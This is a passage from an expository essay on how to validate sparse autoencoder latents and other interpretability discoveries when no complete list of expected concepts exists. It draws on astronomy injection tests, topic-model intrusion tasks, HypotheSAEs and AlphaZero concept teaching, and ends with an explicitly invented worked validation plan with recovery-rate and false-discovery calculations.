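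The project also planted odd objects in test data, which lets researchers score an algorithm on how many it recovers as well as on the quality of its top results. *Astroinformatics Challenges from Next-generation Radio Continuum Surveys* (2016) gives a large ring as an example of a source that such a search should find. The ring's brightness in any one pixel is only half the noise level, so neither the human eye nor standard software would detect it. Someone can plant such a ring without any theory of what might produce it, so injections can extend beyond known types of object, but only to patterns that someone can describe. EMU has since revealed real rings, called odd radio circles, though astronomers now also search for these with methods designed to detect particular objects.

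*Discovery of Odd Radio Circles and Other Peculiars* (2025) notes that most machine-learning methods return many anomalies of no scientific interest. One response is to let the user decide what is interesting. *Astronomaly* (2020) introduced a system in which an algorithm first ranks objects by how isolated they are from the rest of the data. The user then scores a few of them from 0 to 5, and the system raises the rank of objects it predicts the user will score highly. *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (2026) explains that the system can still explore parts of the data where the user has scored few objects.

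This makes a good result harder to interpret. A user who gives every instrument fault a 0 will see fewer of them, which is useful. But a user who doesn't recognise a new kind of object may also give it a 0, and the system will then hide similar ones. A score based on the user's ratings would improve as a result. The same could happen if researchers trained a tool to rank latents they found easy to interpret highest.

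*AnomalyMatch* (2025) combines user feedback with a neural network that learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Its developers applied it to 99.6 million image cutouts from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive* (2025) reports that they began with three labelled examples, all edge-on discs of gas and dust around young stars, and added other interesting objects to the training set as they found them. The search was therefore partly supervised, and its results depended on what the users noticed during it.

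Many of the objects it found had no reference in the literature, which the developers take as evidence that the method can identify new systems. This does show that the method can find objects others have not reported. It is weaker evidence that the method can find new types of object, because an unreported galaxy of a familiar type or an image fault would also have no reference. The number of finds also does not show how many similar objects remain in the archive.

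### Signals missing from the injections

A completeness map can also mislead because it only measures how well a search finds the kinds of planets that were injected. Some planets orbit a pair of stars, and their transits vary in timing and shape. The Kepler search is designed to find regular transits, so the catalogue contains none of the confirmed planets of this type and lists the stars they orbit as false positives. Every injected planet had regular transits, so the map doesn't show this gap. Thompson and colleagues warn readers not to use the catalogue to estimate how common these planets are.

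The tests also injected only one planet per star, so they did not measure how planets in the same system affect the search. A short-period planet can make a longer-period planet around the same star harder to detect. Bryson and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting for this could raise the rate of longer-period planets around such stars by up to 16%. Absorption in SAEs is a similar fault, and a test that planted only unrelated features would miss it.

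Astronomers deal with some of these gaps by injecting signals that violate the search's assumptions. The 2010 gravitational-wave search used waveforms for objects that do not spin, but black holes often do, so Abadie and colleagues also injected signals from spinning black holes. The search recovered these signals less well, and the upper limits on how common mergers involving spinning black holes are rose by about 16%. The team could then report how much the simpler waveforms weakened the search instead of assuming the effect was small.

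Recovery rates can also be used to set those upper limits, which make a search informative even when it finds nothing. If a tool recovers half of the planted features of some type, it has only a 6% chance of missing all of four real ones, assuming the real ones are equally easy to find and the misses are independent. So if it reports none, there are probably fewer than four. This calculation isn't possible for a type of feature that has no planted examples.

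### What carries over to neural networks

The closest equivalent of Kepler's test would be to add a new direction to a real language model's activations on a chosen share of inputs, train an SAE on the result, and check whether any latent matches the added direction. Varying the direction's frequency and strength would produce a completeness map, with the model's own features as the background. Some of the added directions should depend on existing features, so that absorption can occur.

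A direction added to a network's activations would imitate a learned one less faithfully than an artificial transit imitates a real one. Kepler records only brightness, so an added dip differs from a real one only in small effects, such as those of a planet covering a pulsating patch of its star. The network did not learn the added direction, and its later layers may not use it. The test would therefore measure whether the SAE recovers added directions from the activations, not whether it finds what the network uses in its computations.

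Gravitational-wave astronomers also have widely separated detectors whose noise is mostly unrelated. Two SAEs trained on one network's activations are not independent in this way, but separately trained networks come closer. A validator could imitate time shifts by matching latents from two such networks by their activity on the same texts, then repeating the matching after pairing each text with a different one. The second round would show how many matches arise by chance. It would not detect matches caused by quirks in training text that both networks share. LIGO's time shifts similarly cannot account for disturbances that affect both sites, so Abbott and colleagues checked for those separately.

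Astronomers can also use physical theory to estimate what they miss. General relativity predicts the waveform of two merging black holes, and geometry gives the chance that a planet's orbit lines up with the telescope, which is about 1 in 200 for a planet like Earth around a star like the Sun. Astronomers can therefore count planets that never pass in front of their stars in their estimates. No comparable theory predicts how many features a language model has, what share are rare, or what shapes they take, so a recovery rate for planted features is harder to turn into an estimate of what the tool missed.

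Researchers who study neural networks can repeat observations more easily than astronomers can. Astronomers using Kepler had to wait for at least three transits, and two black holes merge only once, but a researcher can run a network on the same input as often as needed. Astronomers also cannot remove a planet to see whether the dips in a star's brightness stop, while a researcher can change one word of the input, switch off a latent, or train the network again from a different starting point.

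## Testing a single discovery without a list of expected concepts

Astronomers use a completeness map to describe a whole search. But a researcher who has found one interesting latent may only want to know whether it corresponds to something real, and can often find out without knowing what the tool missed.

A discovery can be "real" in several senses. Peng and colleagues list a latent from an SAE trained on news headlines with the description "Protests or actions of dissent". The description could be wrong, or the latent could be an accident of one training run. Even if neither is true, protest may not affect clicks. Each possibility needs its own test, but none of the tests requires a list of concepts the researcher expected.

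### Describing a latent

Researchers test a latent's automatic description by having a language model use it to predict which other texts activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 active and 100 inactive texts for each latent, so guessing would score 0.5. For SAEs with 32,768 latents, the descriptions scored 0.72 on average, and a quarter scored above 0.8.

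This detects descriptions that are too narrow, such as "contains the word protest", better than ones that are too broad. Suppose a latent responds only to basketball, but its description is "about sport", and the test uses 100 active and 100 inactive texts. If 3% of the inactive texts are about other sports, the description correctly classifies all 100 active texts and 97 of the inactive ones, for a score of 0.985. If all the inactive texts were about other sports, the score would be 0.5. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use a harder contrast to write descriptions, comparing texts that activate the latent strongly with texts that activate it weakly.

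A high score is also weak evidence of what an SAE learned in training, since SAEs with nearly random directions can score almost as well as ordinary ones. A low score is ambiguous too, because the latent may mix familiar concepts rather than represent an unconceived one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a latent that is active on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers franchise. No short description fits all three, but each is familiar, and an SAE 32 times as large had separate latents for them. A researcher who discards every latent that scores below a threshold will lose both these mixtures and any latents for unconceived concepts, without knowing which was which.

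### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Researchers faced this problem earlier with topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They often judged a topic model by its likelihood, which measures how well it predicts the words in new documents. In 2009 Jonathan Chang and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the topics.

In the word intrusion task, a person sees the five most typical words of a topic and one word from another topic, and has to find the intruder. The intruder is easy to find in "judge, jury, oven, trial, verdict, court". If the topic has no recognisable theme, the person has to guess, and will be right about one time in six. In the topic intrusion task, the person sees a document's title, an excerpt from it and four topics, and has to find the topic that the model did not assign to the document.

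*Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) reports that models with higher likelihood had less coherent topics. *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content with word frequency* (2012) describes the correlation between likelihood and human judgement as negative, while *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) describes it only as low. A better statistical fit did not make the topics easier for people to understand, much as better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has the right latents.

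Word intrusion has an advantage over automated description because nobody has to name the theme. People may see that five words belong together before they can name what the words share. But they still have to recognise the theme. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) treats coherence as human readers' sense that a set of terms points to an identifiable category. A topic made up of organic chemistry terms would look random to most people but obvious to a chemist. According to *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), researchers have rarely, if ever, run the task on specialist collections, partly because human annotation is expensive. A validator should therefore choose people who know the field, and should not treat their failure as proof that a topic is meaningless.

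### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) assumes that people and networks divide up the world differently, and proposes coining new words for a network's concepts. One of its examples is a unit whose activity correlates fairly well with whether a text is positive or negative. Its discoverers called it the "sentiment neuron", but a familiar name encourages researchers to see the concept they were hoping for. Hewitt and colleagues would write the concept as sentiment with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

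Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary words may capture any concept, but they argue that people would struggle to communicate if they had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. If a concept takes a paragraph to explain, a procedure that allows only a short phrase will give it a low score, so a validator can allow longer descriptions and check whether predictions on new texts improve.

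Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems which outperform people will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because people do not yet know how to do what those systems do. That is plausible for game-playing systems, but we cannot infer from it how many latents in a given SAE lack a human name.

Coining a word does not show that it refers to anything, but researchers can test how the word affects a model. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added a new word to the language model Gemma-3-4B-IT. They trained only that word's embedding, so that using the word to describe the desired answer produced a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms for the new word, its list included "lack". Few people would connect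 "lack" with short answers, yet it had a causal effect on the model. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym.

Such synonyms could be a problem for automated scoring. If one language model writes a description and another uses it to make predictions, both might interpret the words in a way that a person would not. The description would then score well even though people couldn't tell from it what the latent represents. For latents that matter to a conclusion, people should do the prediction task as well.

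### Training the tool again

A latent with an accurate description could still be an artifact of one training run. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same network, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

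Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. The overlap rose with longer training, but fell when the SAE had more latents or could use more of them at a time. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones, and earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap between smaller ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2.

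Latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average. One exception was a latent that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, although its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who trained only the other SAE would probably have missed this concept, and keeping only shared latents would have discarded it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be taken as a complete list of what the network uses.

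In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that each latent would reappear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and for the network's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text. But unstable latents could still reflect real features. In generated data, some true features took up several dimensions. Each SAE found the same small subspace but divided it along different directions, so the individual latents did not reappear. Similarly, two SAEs can cut the circle of weekdays at different points.

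If a latent has no match in another SAE, a validator should check whether a few of the other SAE's latents can together reconstruct its direction. If they can, the other SAE probably represents the concept in another form. If the reconstruction fails in several runs, the claim that the network represents the concept needs support from another test.

### A theory that predicts agreement

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that SAE latents should be more stable than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. They assume the linear representation hypothesis and suppose that a network has a fixed set of features, which they call atoms.

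They prove that if such a set exists, and the texts explore its combinations richly enough, no other dictionary can describe every representation exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer features in total would sometimes need at least twice as many active ones. They then prove that an SAE too small to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones, under these assumptions:

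- Every representation is exactly a sum of atoms, and the directions are distinct enough that the representation determines which atoms are active.
- Exactly $K$ atoms are active on each text. Whenever one atom is active, there is at least some minimum chance that any other given atom is not.
- The strengths of the active atoms vary over their whole range, without concentrating on particular values or combinations.
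- The SAE uses the correct $K$, and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.

Let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which atom $i$ is active, and let $p_{(j)}$ be that share for the $j$-th most common of the $M$ atoms. An SAE with $m$ latents is certain to recover atom $i$ if:

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

The atom has to be common compared with all the atoms ranked below $m$ put together. The constant $C$ depends on how close a match counts as recovery, but not on the size of the SAE. If frequencies fall in proportion to the inverse square of the rank, the number of atoms that meet this condition grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, so an SAE with a hundred times as many latents is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees. Another version of the theorem allows some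 atoms to imply others, as "dog" implies "animal".

Some of these assumptions are doubtful for real SAEs. Nobody knows the correct $K$, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the fact that training can settle on many different dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg therefore derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

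Their theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. Of the 4,096 latents in one of the smaller SAEs, 73% had a match in each of five larger SAEs for Google's embedding model, and 69% did for Nvidia's. Two latents matched if their decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. Matching latents by activity instead gave 60% and 66%.

SAEs trained on different datasets should also share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of SAE latents matched across pairs of datasets. For PCA, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

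The remaining prediction is that a large enough SAE will have latents for both a general concept and its special cases. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this with labelled lists of word beginnings, places and species, so this part of their evidence is a rediscovery test. The two largest SAE sizes recovered these concepts best. In the SAE with 512 latents, the latent for words starting with "a" detected 96% of those starting with "ab". This fell to 24% in an SAE with 2,048 latents and returned to 95% in the largest. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest ones, so absorption may partly come from allowing too few active latents.

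### What agreement can and cannot rule out

The figures of 30% and 70% measure different things. Paulo and Belrose compared two large SAEs of the same size and counted every latent. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg followed the latents of a small SAE into larger ones, and a small SAE has room mostly for common features. The roughly 3,000 latents that persisted equal only about 2% of the number in the largest SAE. The studies also used different kinds of network. The 70% figure therefore gives little reason to expect rare concepts to be stable, since the theory itself predicts that common features will be stable.

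A similarity of 0.7 is also a fairly loose standard. Suppose a small SAE has a latent for "tree by a sidewalk" that mixes the directions for "tree" and "sidewalk" equally, and those directions are at right angles. Its similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707, so it will count as matched if a larger SAE has a latent for either one. In one check, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg counted only pairs in which neither latent had another possible partner, which excludes the mixed latent if the other SAE has a latent for each of its parts. The overlap between datasets hardly changed, at 25 to 57%, so mixtures of this kind cannot explain most of the matches.

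Agreement between runs can also come from a bias in the method. PCA gives the same directions every time on the same data, so it would pass a test that compares different seeds. Yet in the image tests described earlier, its components reached the required precision for only 8% of the scene classes. Likewise, if two SAEs both absorb "starts with S" into their latents for the word "short", they will agree on faulty latents.

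Comparing separately trained networks rules out more explanations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg compared the largest SAEs for the two embedding models, counting two latents as a match if their activity had a correlation of at least 0.7. They found about 11,000 matches, or about 8% of the latents in each SAE. One matched pair responds to species of milkvetch, a genus of flowering plants. Both SAEs had the same design and learned from the same texts, so some matches may reflect patterns in the texts that any network would preserve. Repeating the comparison with untrained networks would show how many matches arise this way.

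### Predicting an outcome on new data

A concept that helps predict something in new data is useful even if the latent it came from was unstable. Movva and colleagues built HypotheSAEs on this idea. The method turns descriptions of predictive latents into hypotheses, for example about which of two headlines will get more clicks.

The description can lose some of the latent's predictive power. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Let $P$ and $R$ be the precision and recall with which the description matches the latent. Movva and colleagues prove that:

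$$S_{\text{description}} \ge S_{\text{latent}} - \frac{1 - \min(P, R)}{\min(q_{\text{latent}},\, q_{\text{description}})}$$

Here $q$ is the share of texts on which the latent is inactive, or the share that the description does not fit. Suppose both shares are 0.9 and the latent has a difference of 0.20. The formula guarantees that the description keeps a difference of at least 0.09 if precision and recall are both 0.9, but it guarantees nothing if they are both 0.7. A vague description can therefore make a good latent look useless, so a researcher whose hypothesis fails should check the latent's own predictive power before giving up on the latent.

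Movva and colleagues tested the hypotheses on texts that they had not used to train the SAE, select latents or write descriptions. A language model marked which texts fitted each description, without using the SAE. They then used a regression to test whether each hypothesis still predicted the outcome when the regression also included the other 19 for that dataset. They required a p-value below 0.0025, to allow for testing 20 hypotheses at once.

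They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic clusters embeddings of the texts. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome and asks a language model to describe its units. HypoGeniC gives a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses. The table also includes the average F1 score from a separate test, in which the methods had to recover topics that people had already assigned to encyclopedia articles and congressional bills:

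| Method | Headlines, significant of 20 | Restaurant reviews, significant of 20 | Congressional speeches, significant of 20 | Total of 60 | Average F1 on known topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 0.57 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | 0.21 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | 0.51 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | 0.17 |

HypotheSAEs came first on both measures. Among the other methods, success on known topics did not reliably predict success on new data. BERTopic recovered known topics almost as well as HypotheSAEs and far better than NLParam, but it produced only about as many significant hypotheses as NLParam, including just one for the headlines. NLParam and HypoGeniC are expensive to run, so they learned from at most 20,000 examples, and the comparison on the two larger datasets is therefore not entirely even.

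The test on known topics was also easier than a search for unlisted ones, because Movva and colleagues used the five or fifteen most common topics in each collection and told each method how many to find. Some matches were still inexact. For example, HypotheSAEs described a topic about roads in the northeastern United States as highways in New York State. If it makes a similar mistake with an unlisted concept, researchers will have no label to check the description against.

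The results on new data don't depend on those topics, and they are the better evidence that the method produces useful hypotheses. But they are modest. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock differed from the others by 0.16 in the outcome, but this property alone had an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. All 20 headline hypotheses together reached 0.69.

### How new is a hypothesis?

Movva and colleagues also checked whether their hypotheses added anything to earlier research. A 2016 study of congressional speeches had listed 300 short phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant when the regression included the phrases. For headlines, five hypotheses from an earlier study gave an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15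 from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

This is a good test of whether a result adds to a particular set of variables, but not of whether the result would surprise anyone. For example, one of the congressional hypotheses is that Democrats criticise tax breaks for the wealthy, which would surprise few people who follow American politics. The method can find unguessed concepts, but it is poorly suited to unconceived ones because every hypothesis has to be expressed as a short description.

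A hypothesis can also predict an outcome well without revealing anything new. HypoGeniC explained slightly more of the variation in restaurant ratings than HypotheSAEs did, partly with hypotheses such as that the reviewer was disappointed with the meal, which nearly restates the rating. And a real concept can fail the test because it is unrelated to the chosen outcome.

An overall result may also hide opposite effects. If mentioning protest attracted readers to political headlines and put them off celebrity ones, the average effect could be zero. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for other variables, such as the subject of the headline.

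Whether a researcher needs separate test data depends on how they chose the hypotheses. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for generating and testing hypotheses on a large scale, and notes that training an SAE on outside texts in effect generates the hypotheses in advance. A researcher could then test every latent on the whole dataset without the double dipping that troubles biologists, but would need a stricter threshold. With 10,000 latents, the usual correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.000005.

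### Changing the feature

A concept can predict an outcome without causing it. The headlines came from experiments that randomly showed readers of the website Upworthy one of two versions, so the choice of headline caused the difference in clicks. But a headline that mentions surprise usually differs from the other version in other ways too. To find out whether surprise matters, a researcher can write pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention it, predict which will do better, and show them to new readers. The biologists who removed *Foxi1* from mice tested the ionocyte in the same way.

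A researcher can strengthen a latent's direction inside a network, or switch it off, and then observe the output. In the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. When they strengthened vectors for themes that people had labelled, the program played better on puzzles with the matching theme, so the vectors affected play in the expected way. Since the themes were already known, this is again evidence about the method, not about a new concept.

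The same test can work without labels if the researcher states the expected effect in advance. For the protest latent, the researcher could predict that switching it off will make the network less likely to continue a news report with words about marches and police, but won't change the recipes it writes. Stating this in advance matters because someone who has already seen the altered output can nearly always think of a description that fits it. The researcher should also make equally large changes along random directions and the directions of other latents for comparison, since any large enough change will disturb the output.

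A successful intervention shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the latent detects the concept wherever it occurs. If a latent for "short" has absorbed "starts with S", changing it may affect both meaning and spelling, and a researcher who predicted only one would count the test as a success. It is therefore as important to predict what should stay the same as what should change.

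A failed test can also mislead, because other directions in the network may carry the same information, so that switching off one latent has little effect. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied may be an example. If switching off one latent has no effect, the researcher can switch off the group of latents that covers the same subspace before deciding that the network does not use the concept.

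### Teaching a concept to chess grandmasters

All the tests so far are easier to run when somebody can say what the concept is. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) avoided the need to describe the concept by testing whether people could learn it from examples. Their published study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is the closest anyone in this literature has come to validating concepts that people may not have conceived of.

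AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it chose with those along worse ones. For each candidate concept, they looked for a vector with few non-zero entries whose dot product with the activations was higher along the chosen continuation. The search needs no labels, though they had first checked the method on labelled concepts. They searched positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because a concept that explained the difference was probably learned late in training.

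They then filtered the candidates in two ways. To test whether a concept was teachable, they found positions that fitted its vector and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that had picked the same move as the final version in less than 20% of those positions. They then measured its progress on other positions that fitted the vector. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

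The novelty test used AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games and from games between grandmasters. A concept passed if combinations of patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept's vector better than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates survived both filters. Passing makes a concept more likely to be new but doesn't prove it, because a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in play.

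Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help. Then they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, without any name or description of the concept. Finally they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the phases at random, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

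| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight gains, two losses and a total gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain could still be statistically significant, but much less clearly. If we ignore the size of the changes, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers call the study a proof of concept because of the small sample.

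A more serious problem is that no grandmaster studied a different set of AlphaZero's moves for comparison. The players may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that such strong players already look for moves of this kind. But their experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero gives some reason to think the examples improved the players' chess in general. Training on a concept's positions improved that version's play on randomly chosen positions too, and by more than training on random positions did.

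A larger study could separate these explanations by testing every player on two sets of concepts and teaching only one set. If the players improved equally on both, they would have learned something about AlphaZero's style. If they improved more on the taught set, that would be evidence that they had learned the concepts themselves.

The players described moves as "something new" and "not natural", which supports the claim that the ideas were unfamiliar. In one position, a player chose the ordinary developing move. AlphaZero instead moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, which later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That player's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

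Schut and colleagues still find it hard to say what the examples of a concept have in common. They describe one concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify. A description test might have rejected these concepts for that reason. But the difficulty could also mean that a vector groups positions that share no single idea, and a gain of two puzzles cannot rule this out.

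Researchers could run a similar test on an SAE latent with far fewer resources. They would show people texts that activate the latent and texts that do not, without describing the latent, and then ask them to sort new texts. A comparison group would study texts sorted by some other latent and take the same final test. If the first group did clearly better but could not explain how they were sorting the texts, the researchers would have evidence for a concept that automated description had missed.

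## A worked validation plan with numbers

The team and results in this example are invented, but the formulas are standard and the published studies mentioned are real. The team has trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on one layer of a language model. It claims that the SAE finds most of the unlisted concepts in the model, and that most of what the SAE reports is real.

A tool could satisfy one half of this claim but not the other, so a validator from outside the team tests each half separately. Before seeing any results, the validator defines "most" as more than half. A latent counts as a reported candidate if it reappears when the team retrains the SAE and its description predicts its activity on 40 texts.

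### Planting features in three frequency bands

The validator draws 300 random directions and pairs each with an arbitrary rule that the model is unlikely to represent already, such as "mentions both a river and a price". When a text meets a rule, the validator adds that rule's direction to the model's activations. A hundred rules are common (met by more than 1 text in 100), a hundred are rare (met by fewer than 1 in 10,000), and the remaining hundred fall in between. The team then trains its SAE on the altered activations without seeing the rules.

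A planted feature counts as recovered if the latent matched to it one-to-one has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it and passes the team's filters, since users never see latents that the filters discard. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) applies the same similarity threshold to generated data. It divides 1,024 known features into equal groups by frequency and strength and calculates a recovery rate for each group.

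The SAE recovers 85 of the common features, 50 of the medium ones and 6 of the rare ones. The overall rate of 47% has little meaning because it depends on the validator's choice to plant equal numbers of features in each band.

Rare features are hard to find partly because an SAE gets few chances to learn them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) attributes a failure to find purple underparts in a set of bird photographs to the small number of birds that have them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that infrequent activation slows learning under ordinary training. It also proves that rescaling the updates can give rare and common features the same local learning rate, and its redesigned SAE detected rare features better on generated data. The 6% therefore applies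 only to this team's SAE and training method, so another SAE would need its own test.

### Reweighting the recovery rates

To estimate recovery for a different mix of concepts, the validator multiplies each band's recovery rate $r_k$ by the share $w_k$ of concepts in that band and adds the results. Epidemiologists call this direct standardisation, and use it to compare populations of different ages. If the validator planted $n_k$ features in each band, the estimate and its standard error are:

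$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{w_k^2\, r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k}}$$

Suppose a typical labelled list is 80% common, 15% medium and 5% rare. The estimate is then 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.06, or about 76%. For unlisted concepts, the validator assumes a mix of 10%, 30% and 60%, which gives 27%. Nobody knows the true mix, so the validator tries others too:

| Assumed mix (common / medium / rare) | Estimated recovery | 95% interval |
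|---|---|---|
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 76% | 70–82% |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 59% | 54–63% |
| Equal thirds | 47% | 43–51% |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 27% | 23–31% |
| 1 / 16 / 83 | 14% | 10–18% |

The bottom row comes from a real SAE. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) sorts latents of a GPT-2 SAE by frequency and counts 24 common, 511 medium and 2,599 rare ones. Its frequency bands may differ from the validator's, and the counts leave out any feature the SAE failed to learn. They are still a good reason to try a mix with an even larger share of rare concepts than the validator first assumed.

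The intervals cover only the uncertainty from planting a limited number of features. They are much narrower than the differences between rows, so planting another thousand features would help less than learning something about the mix.

The validator can also work out which mixes of concepts would make the claim true. The medium band's rate is exactly 50%, so its share doesn't matter. The rate for common concepts is 35 percentage points above 50%, and the rate for rare ones is 44 points below. The SAE therefore finds most unlisted concepts only if common ones outnumber rare ones by more than 44 to 35, or about five to four.

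All of this assumes that an unlisted concept is as easy to find as a planted one of the same frequency. If the SAE recovered unlisted concepts at two thirds of the planted rates, it would find about 51% of them, even if their mix of frequencies matched the labelled list.

### Counting candidates on null data

For the other half of the claim, the validator goes back to the unaltered activations, where 2,000 candidates pass the filters. The validator then gives each text the activations of a different text of the same length, writes new descriptions and applies the filters again. The activations are still realistic but no longer have anything to do with the words, so a description can fit only by chance or because of something like a token's position. This time 240 candidates pass. The estimated false discovery share is:

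$$\frac{\text{candidates on null data}}{\text{candidates on real data}} = \frac{240}{2{,}000} = 12\%$$

Researchers who identify proteins estimate their errors in a similar way. They compare measurements of peptides, which are fragments of proteins, with a database of real sequences and a database of decoys, such as reversed sequences. *Using the entrapment sequence method as a standard to evaluate key steps* states that this method assumes false matches are equally numerous in both databases.

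That assumption can fail if some errors occur only in real data. *Scaling K2. II. Assembly of a Fully Automated C5 Planet Candidate Catalog* (2020) uses inverted light curves to estimate the reliability of a planet search, and notes that this method assumes false alarms persist when the curves are inverted. The shuffled texts have a similar weakness. For example, a latent might respond to the phrase "living room" but have the description "homes and furniture". The description may fit most of the 40 texts in the filter and then fail on a larger set. Such near misses rarely occur on shuffled data, because no description is nearly right when the activations are unrelated to the words.

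A validator with a labelled outcome could use a stricter null. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used whether a film review was positive as the outcome and made an artificial partner, called a knockoff, for each of 512 latents. Knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the real latents do, but carry no extra information about the outcome. A latent passed if it was clearly more useful than its knockoff for predicting the outcome. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 passed. Some of the other 383, which Enkhbayar describes as noise or spurious correlations, may be real but unrelated to the outcome. The 512 were the most active of 32,768 latents, so the test left out most of the rare ones.

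### Testing a random sample of unlisted candidates

Of the team's 2,000 candidates, 600 match a labelled concept and 1,400 do not. The validator draws 60 of the 1,400 at random and tests each description on 400 new texts. A language model marks which texts fit the description, without access to the SAE, and the validator compares the marks with the latent's activity using a threshold set in advance. Forty-five of the 60 candidates hold up, or 75%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives:

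$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{60}} = 0.75 \pm 0.11$$

The interval runs from 64 to 86%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that this simple formula, called the Wald interval, often contains the true value less reliably than it should. For small samples they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$:

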